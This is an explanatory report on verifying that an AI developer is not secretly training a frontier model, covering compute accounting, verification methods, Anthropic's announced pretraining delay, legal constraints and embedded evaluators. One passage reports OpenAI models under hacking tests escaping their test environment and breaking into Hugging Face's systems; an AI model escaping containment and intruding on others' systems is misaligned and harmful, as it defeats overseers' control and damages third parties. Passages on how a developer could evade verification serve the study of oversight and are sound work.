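# How an AI developer could show its rivals that it is not secretly training a frontier model

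## What a claim of "not training" asserts and what a rival would have to check

When an AI developer says that it has stopped or delayed training its next model, it makes a claim about events inside data centres that its competitors cannot enter. Competitors that held back would fall behind if the developer kept training. Verification means settling such claims with evidence. One party, the prover, tries to show that it is keeping its word, and a verifier (a rival, an auditor, a government or an international body) decides whether to believe it. Researchers took these two terms from computer security and much else from arms control, where states have spent decades checking what their adversaries do with missiles and reactors.

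A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest training run. The model works through a very large body of text and other data, predicting what comes next, and software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program or a proof, a scoring system grades the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, for customers or for the developer's own research.

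All of this runs on specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's. Developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster to work on one job, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. The field calls this computing power "compute" and measures it in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes.

Verifiers concentrate on compute because the other ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and take up almost no space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five technical reasons for focusing on compute: frontier AI requires it, large amounts of it are comparatively easy to detect, an owner can deny it to others, it can be measured, and few companies have much of it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspecting the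 finished model is much less useful, because current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much about it to an outsider.

### Four things "not training" can mean

The narrowest version of the claim is that the developer is not pretraining a model. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement is an example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that it covers the next model's pretraining but not all of the company's research and development. This narrow claim is also the easiest to check, because pretraining a frontier model keeps a great many chips working in step for weeks or months, with heavy data traffic between them, and few other jobs do that.

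A developer could also claim that it is doing no reinforcement learning. This is a stronger promise, because reinforcement learning can make an existing model more capable without any new pretraining. It is also harder to check, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) includes this inference in its cost estimates. For example, a model being trained to program first writes many candidate programs for each problem, and the chips perform the same operation then as when the model answers customers. The difference is that training software then uses the output to update the model, whereas a customer only reads it.

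That overlap weakens one of the more promising technical ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the data that can pass in and out of a group of chips, for example 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's answers but not the updates that a large distributed training run has to exchange. Such a limit could separate pretraining from serving customers, but it would do much less to separate serving customers from the part of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its attempts.

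The third version is that no training run exceeds a ceiling, set in FLOP. Scher and Thiergart include such a ceiling on pretraining among their example policy goals, partly because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk. If the ceiling counts everything that goes into a model, the verifier has to measure how much work took place as well as recognise its type, add it up over months and across sites, and decide whether the total is just under or just over the ceiling. Distributed training makes this harder, since several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, and the verifier would then have to watch fairly small sites as well as large ones. The versions are not strictly ranked by difficulty, since a high ceiling on pretraining alone is easier to check than a ban on all reinforcement learning.

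The hardest claim to check is that a developer is doing no research towards its next model. Most research leaves a far smaller footprint than a final run, and there is a great deal of it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runts accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the shares at 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments use chips less efficiently. Still, if OpenAI's proportion holds at other frontier developers, a company could truthfully say it had cancelled its final run while continuing about nine-tenths of its research computing.

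A verifier therefore needs to know which of the four claims it is testing before choosing a method. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by a group that builds verification tools, asks the same of companies and governments, on the grounds that some tools work for several rules and others for only one.

### A reference run

Suppose a secret training run takes 5×10^26 FLOP on chips that each deliver 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. That is 1.25×10^12 chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days, so the developer needs about 161,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, they would draw about 225 megawatts. They would make up 16% of a fleet of a million chips.

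The size is realistic, though somewhat dated. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year at that pace, the largest run would use 2.5×10^27 FLOP, which would take about 800,000 of the same chips 90 days.

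The number of chips needed is proportional to the FLOP and inversely proportional to the length of the run and the useful speed of each chip.

Useful speed is the least certain of these. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, has a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the reference run assumes that the developer gets about 40% of the peak. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and connections. At those rates, the reference run would need between 186,000 and 433,000 chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and less in their appendix. Even with the main-text figures, 5×10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning would occupy between 325,000 and 1.3 million chips for the same 90 days. A secret reinforcement learning programme would be harder to recognise than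 pretraining, but it would use much more of the fleet.

Newer hardware would reduce both the number of chips and the power needed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one Nvidia GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s and draws about 2.1 kilowatts, so the reference run would need about 64,000 GB200s and 133 megawatts. A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Over 180 days, the original run would need only 80,000 H100s and 113 megawatts, whereas finishing it in six weeks would take 344,000 H100s. Long runs are not unusual, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the original run's 14.5 million chip-days would cost between $520 million and just over $1 billion.

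Whether a company could hide a run of this size depends on how many chips it has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same total capacity). The last column compares the reference run with each median estimate.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Reference run as share of median |
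|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 14% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 26% |

A fleet of a million chips is ordinary for a frontier developer. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips alone, though Epoch AI counts each as only about two-thirds of an H100.

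Fleets have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's fleet had quadrupled too, the reference run would shrink to about 3% of it. But training runs also grow, and a run five times larger on a fleet four times larger would take up 17%, close to the share in the original example. The run's share of the fleet is a better guide than the chip count, which goes out of date within months.

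### Declared and undeclared compute

A developer will find it harder to show that no such run exists than to show that one does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can prove it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, while a state without the capability can only accumulate evidence of its absence. Such a state may give a very credible account of what one team does and still be unable to show that no other team exists.

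They also see a way to narrow the problem by accounting for chip-time, which is finite. An hour that a chip spent on a job the verifier has confirmed can't have gone to a secret run, so the more chip-time the developer accounts for, the smaller the largest run it could be hiding. In the million-chip example, the reference run needs 16% of all chip-time over 90 days, so the developer must account for more than 84% to rule it out. To rule out the same run spread over 180 days, it must account for more than 92%.

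Outside estimates are not that precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of OpenAI's fleet is 934,000 H100-equivalents wide, nearly six times the number of chips in the reference run. The developer, or the cloud companies it rents from, would have to supply the numbers, and someone would have to check them.

The check has two parts. An early version appears in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which separates unauthorised training from unauthorised data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper whose subtitle begins "Six Layers of Verification", developed the idea into a fuller framework. Under their scheme, developers and cloud companies declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four things to establish:

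- that the declared jobs really took place as described;
- that those jobs obeyed the rules;
- that the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
- that no large undeclared clusters exist, whether in one place or scattered over many.

The simplest way to divide a claim of not training is by hardware. The first three items concern declared compute, the chips and data centres that the developer has disclosed. Together they cover whether that compute is doing what the developer declared and nothing else. The fourth concerns undeclared compute, and so whether the declaration is complete. A declaration can be accurate in every line and still omit some hardware.

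Under the framework, a cheat needs to get past only one of the four checks and will pick the one most likely to fail, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the worst check. Suppose a verifier would notice a falsely described job 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The regime is then about 30% effective against a well-informed cheat, and better checks on job descriptions would not raise that figure. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover might combine small violations of different kinds, none of them large enough to count alone. To address this, they propose setting the threshold for each check well below the threshold for the rule, for instance at half.

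They limit their scope to "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The reference run uses 161,000 chips, so a method that could barely detect 5,000 would have ample margin. Research on small clusters falls below that scale, so much of a developer's work on its next model could go undetected even if all these methods worked.

A developer could rent undeclared compute instead of building a secret data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their hardware, and according to Epoch AI, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By then, Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s, and the reference run would need a little over 1% of that number.

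### Ways of checking

Baker and colleagues' six layers are largely separate ways of carrying out all four checks. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the hardware, either taps that record traffic between chips or sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These three need little new technology, but they work less well when the people who know the secret are few and loyal. The technical layers could be more exact, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until researchers solve a long list of open problems.

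The Safe AI Forum published a more recent grouping on 24 November 2026, in a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Judging by the labels, oversight-based verification would rely on people with access, such as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's. Proof-based verification would rely on computations that someone else can test. For example, a developer might publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that prevents it from changing its records unnoticed later. A verifier might then use re-execution, which means repeating a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Infrastructure-based verification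 would cover the chips, buildings and power supply, and would include attestation, in which hardware issues a cryptographically signed statement about what it is and what software it is running.

The approaches fail in different cases, which matters more than how they are labeled. Re-execution can confirm that a declared job is genuine but cannot reveal an undeclared cluster. A whistleblower might reveal such a cluster but not know how many FLOP it had performed.

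### Who needs convincing

How much evidence is enough depends on who asks for it. A domestic competitor is the easiest to satisfy, because it shares a legal system with the prover, hires from the same pool of engineers, and may trust a common auditor or regulator. The prover fears losing trade secrets to this competitor. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says that companies worry that rivals will obtain the insights behind their advantage, and that states worry that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

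A foreign laboratory can rely on much less of this, because it would have trouble using courts in the prover's country and may discount a certificate from a regulator whose government would benefit from the deception.

Governments have the strongest means of checking, since they can compel disclosure at home and use satellites and intelligence services abroad. They also need the strictest standard, because another state might be helping to hide the run. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither reveals to the other. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on hardware checks strong enough to use between states. The most optimistic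 estimate was that such checks could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that they could not work at all.

Four questions apply to any evidence in this field, from an electricity bill to an employee's testimony. The first is what the evidence shows, including which of the four meanings of "not training" it supports and whether it concerns declared or undeclared compute. The second is what it misses. Every method leaves a gap, which can be measured against the reference run. A gap of 10,000 chips is tolerable for some purposes, while one of 200,000 is large enough to hide the whole run.

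Harack and colleagues assume a prover that will cheat wherever it can expect to get away with it, so verification should be judged by how much money and time, and how many chips and accomplices, the prover would need to escape detection. Verification does not have to provide certainty. They quote George Shultz, who as US Secretary of State told Congress in 1988, while defending a missile treaty with the Soviet Union, that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

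Evidence detailed enough to convince a rival may also reveal information the rival can use, and parties asked to prove compliance have refused inspection for that reason alone. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks would have meant collecting information about civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including their trade secrets.

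## Anthropic's announced training delay, November 2026 to January 2027

An announcement is the easiest evidence for a developer to offer, but it gives outsiders no access. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The claim was narrow and specific, but Anthropic's position on stopping had changed several times that year.

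### From a dropped commitment to a delay

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety conditions for building more capable models, and dropped its commitment to halt training if its safeguards fell behind. By June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had written in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that they expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. They also wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a developer that carried on while others paused could take the lead.

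OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Anthropic argued at the time that it had no need to slow down while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

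Within a month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, which Amodei called the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

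Anthropic changed these positions publicly, so the changes are not evidence that it lies about its training, but they show that it can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's record as mixed: it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

### What Amodei announced

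*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combined proposals for federal legislation with an account of Anthropic's voluntary measures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the passage about the delay on the web forum LessWrong. In that passage, Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the next model's weights. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

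Amodei says in a footnote that Anthropic's smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had moved in recent months. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new group includes several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

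Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training any model more capable than all those before it before using that model in research meant to improve later ones. Amodei described this as an experiment and recommended that legislation initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still opposed a pause or halt, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

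Favaro and Clark had written in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic itself decided in November that its safeguards fell short, and in January it will decide whether they are good enough or the delay must be extended. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued after OpenAI's August pause that pacing should mean giving a developer enough time to meet a safety bar, not imposing a fixed delay. Anthropic's plan fits that description. However, rivals would at least know when a fixed delay was due to end, whereas they cannot tell whether Anthropic has met a standard that only Anthropic applies.

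The delay covers pretraining alone, whereas OpenAI's August pause covered some reinforcement learning. Neither company claimed to have stopped both.

### What an outsider could check

On 30 November, most of the announcement was impossible to check from outside.

| Claim | Could an outsider check it that day? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November | No | Planning documents, chip reservations, staff who knew the schedule |
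| Pretraining of the next model had not begun | No | Records of what every large cluster was running |
| The research that continued was smaller in scale | No | A stated limit in FLOP, and records of all large jobs |
| More than 100 technical staff were changing jobs | In part, through the staff and their contacts | Personnel records |
| New frontier models would sit out capabilities research for 14 days | No, because the promise concerned future models | Logs of how staff use each new model |
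| Existing models stayed on sale | Yes | Anthropic's public list of products |

It is easier to fake compliance with a delay than with a ban, because the developer has to hide only the start of the run and can train openly afterwards. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's fleet is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. If a company with a fleet that size secretly began the 90-day reference run six weeks before its declared start date, it would use 161,000 chips, or 14% of the fleet, and complete nearly half of the run by that date. To rule this out, a company with that fleet would have to account for more than 86% of its chip-time during those six weeks.

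Later releases provide a weak check. A 90-day run that begins in early January ends in early April, and reinforcement learning and testing must follow. If Anthropic released a much stronger new generation in March, rivals would have reason to ask when training had started. However, a shorter run on more chips could explain an early release, and a company that had started training early could avoid suspicion by delaying the model's release.

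Anthropic did disclose some technical evidence four days after the essay, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the company's pretraining loss curve. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's curve in November and proposed that each developer adopt limits based partly on loss and commit not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

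A loss curve gives rivals a valuable measure of how fast a company's pretraining is improving, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that developers rarely share such data. It is much less useful as evidence of a delay, because a curve for existing models cannot show whether another run is under way, and the company that drew it chose what to include. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could comply with a limit on loss while making its models more capable in other ways.

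No outside evaluator was known to have confirmed the delay by 5 December. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had recently reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at the company. These evaluators had some of the access needed to confirm the delay, but a rival still had only Amodei's word for it.

### A delay or an ordinary gap between runs

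In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a user called Archimedes questioned whether Anthropic had given anything up. Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and could then spend the time and compute on post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pretraining, "as part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause". Another user, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that using it as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle.

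That reply works better against the suspicion of a hidden run than against the natural-cycle objection. Many engineers would know about a secret run on 161,000 chips. But if Anthropic never intended to start in November, there would be no secret run to report. The only false part of the statement would be the word "delayed", and only people who knew the original schedule could contradict it. An employee might also be unsure that anything improper had happened, since schedules slip for many reasons and a manager can describe a slip as caution.

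The public record is consistent with either account. Anthropic released new models in September, in October and on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, but release dates are weak evidence of when it had planned to pretrain the next generation. A planning document dated before the decision would be much better evidence. An evaluator could inspect one and confirm the original start date without publishing anything about the model.

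The objection also concerns what Anthropic did with the chips. A company that postpones a large run can use much of its hardware for reinforcement learning instead. At the rental prices used earlier, 161,000 chips for six weeks would cost roughly $240 million to $490 million, but Anthropic loses that value only if it has nothing else useful to run. If post-training filled the gap, a rival might see little slowdown in the models Anthropic sells, even if everything Anthropic said about pretraining was true.

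Another commenter, Afterimage, argued that Amodei would be unlikely to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because doing so would sacrifice people's trust in Anthropic for very minor gains. This is a reasonable argument for believing the announcement now, but it also implies that such announcements will become less reliable as the stakes rise, when rivals will most want to rely on them.

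### How costly the signal was

Economists call a signal costly when a dishonest sender would lose too much by imitating it. Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If a few months means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of a typical lead.

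However, Anthropic loses the six weeks only if the delay is real. A company that lied would lose no time and risk only exposure, so the length of a delay cannot show that it took place. The staff transfers are better evidence. When senior researchers move off capabilities work, the company loses their output there whether or not its clusters are training a model, and many employees would notice if the moves had not happened.

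Even a genuine delay may have had little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, presents uncertain estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, a six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is accelerating its own development. It then postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effects differ because research that continues during a pretraining delay still contributes to the next model, whereas each 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of that research.

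Lifland and Amodei are measuring different things. A six-week delay could greatly affect which company releases the best model next spring while barely changing when AI becomes dangerous. A competitor deciding whether to match the delay has reason to care about both effects.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, rejects the offer as far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticizes the 14-day wait rather than the pretraining delay. Häggström supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which the company could no longer stop it. The waits would then total 84 days, whereas he thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally. His argument leaves open whether Anthropic is telling the truth, but it does affect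 what rivals can infer from the wait, since a company determined to keep racing could also make a concession that small.

Investors showed no sign of seeing the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that Monday to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report. The report gave no cause for the rise, and one day's movement in a stock that had traded for less than two weeks is weak evidence of what investors thought.

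### False statements to investors

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Amodei was therefore also addressing investors, and American law penalises companies and executives who deceive them.

The main provision is Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A claimant has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. The rule also covers statements made outside formal filings. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sued Elon Musk over Twitter posts about taking the carmaker Tesla private, and Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Investors who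 sued over the same posts lost before a jury in 2023.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter, because it makes a company liable for material errors in the registration statement for a share offering even if the company made them honestly. But it covers only the registration statement, and Amodei published his essay eleven days after trading began.

Some parts of the announcement carry more legal risk than others. The statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining is factual, and company records could prove it false. The promises about January and the 14-day wait are forward-looking statements. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies considerable protection for such statements if they include meaningful warnings or if nobody can show that the speaker knew they were false. The phrase "higher standard of safety" is probably too vague to support a legal claim.

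Private investors would also have to show that the deception cost them money. This is harder when the lie conceals progress, because Anthropic would be further ahead than the market believed. Shareholders who sold too cheaply might have a claim, as might buyers if the scandal lowered the share price. The SEC can act without proving that anyone lost money.

Because Anthropic is now a listed company, competitors have some reason to believe its claims about training. A false claim could bring lawsuits, an SEC investigation and personal penalties for Amodei, so the company's lawyers have a reason to check such claims before publication. But the law only punishes lies after they are discovered, and it doesn't give rivals the right to inspect a data centre. A Chinese laboratory might also doubt that American regulators would pursue a national champion for training too fast.

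### Rivals' responses and antitrust law

OpenAI did not announce a matching delay, but it published its own essay the same day, only hours after Amodei's (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

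Altman had earlier shown more interest in a joint slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. A few days later, he publicly supported pacing AI development and accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a cost, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

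Google had given little reason to expect that it would join the delay. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. As of 5 December, there were no reports of a response from Google, Meta, SpaceX or the leading Chinese laboratories, or of a matching delay anywhere else. Anthropic's own position in June helps explain why. It had expected to pause only if others verifiably did so, and its own delay had not been verified.

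If American companies wanted to match the delay by agreement, they would have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. They could see an agreement to hold back new models that way, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Act does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful.

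A company that delays training on its own does not breach Section 1, which applies only to agreements. Publicly asking rivals to do the same is less clearly safe, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some invitations to collude as unfair competition even when no agreement resulted. Competitors are much freer to lobby together, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed a joint letter asking governments to help build tools for slowing automated AI development. Pachocki's proposal that developers individually adopt similar limits is also less risky than a contract between them, though a court could still infer an agreement from the surrounding evidence.

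Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could provide that support by exempting a pacing agreement from the antitrust laws. Without an exemption, even verification could create legal problems, because competitors that exchange training schedules and cluster records are sharing the kind of information that cartels use. An independent evaluator could instead examine those records and tell rivals only whether the developer had kept its word, which would reduce the legal risk and protect the developer's trade secrets.

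## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic

Anthropic already admits outsiders who might be able to check whether it is secretly training a frontier model. Staff from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, now work in the company's offices. This is probably the closest any frontier developer has come to accepting an inspection. METR published its main report on 5 November 2026, 25 days before Anthropic announced its training delay. The report covered how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so it cannot confirm the delay, but it does show what a developer will let an outsider see, and that the outsider can pass on little of it.

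### METR's access

METR carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model.

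The evaluators worked from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither requested nor received hands-on access to unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

While that work was under way, a METR team started to receive broader, "employee-like access" at Anthropic, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

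Anthropic does not pay METR. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation takes no compensation for its risk assessments but does accept access and free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Anthropic does pay a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced that contract, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

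METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, though it decides what belongs in them. For the November assessment, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, which may explain the difference.

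### The November assessment

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each unreleased model to when most employees could use it, then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

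METR also drew on internal metrics and interviews. One researcher said they used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

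METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half. It argues that more productive researchers give a company good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that the extra compute also produces progress.

Outsiders can't settle that dispute, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

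In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator could compare a public statement about pretraining with an internal schedule in the same way.

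The second episode is less encouraging. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Of everything in the assessment, this check came closest to covering what a rival that doubts a training delay wants to know, which is how the developer is using its chips.

### Whether evaluators could confirm the delay

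METR finished collecting evidence in October, so its report doesn't cover December. But METR saw enough data to confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. With the same kind of access and up-to-date records, an evaluator could probably establish whether a very large pretraining job is running.

| Record | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
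| Logs from the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips | When each job started, how long it ran and on how many chips | Clusters outside that scheduler |
| Chip allocations | Which teams control which clusters | What a team does with its share |
| Budgets and cloud invoices | How much compute the company pays for, including any cluster missing from the logs | Compute that somebody else pays for |
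| Staff assignments | Who works on pretraining and who is on call for large runs | A small group outside the normal structure |

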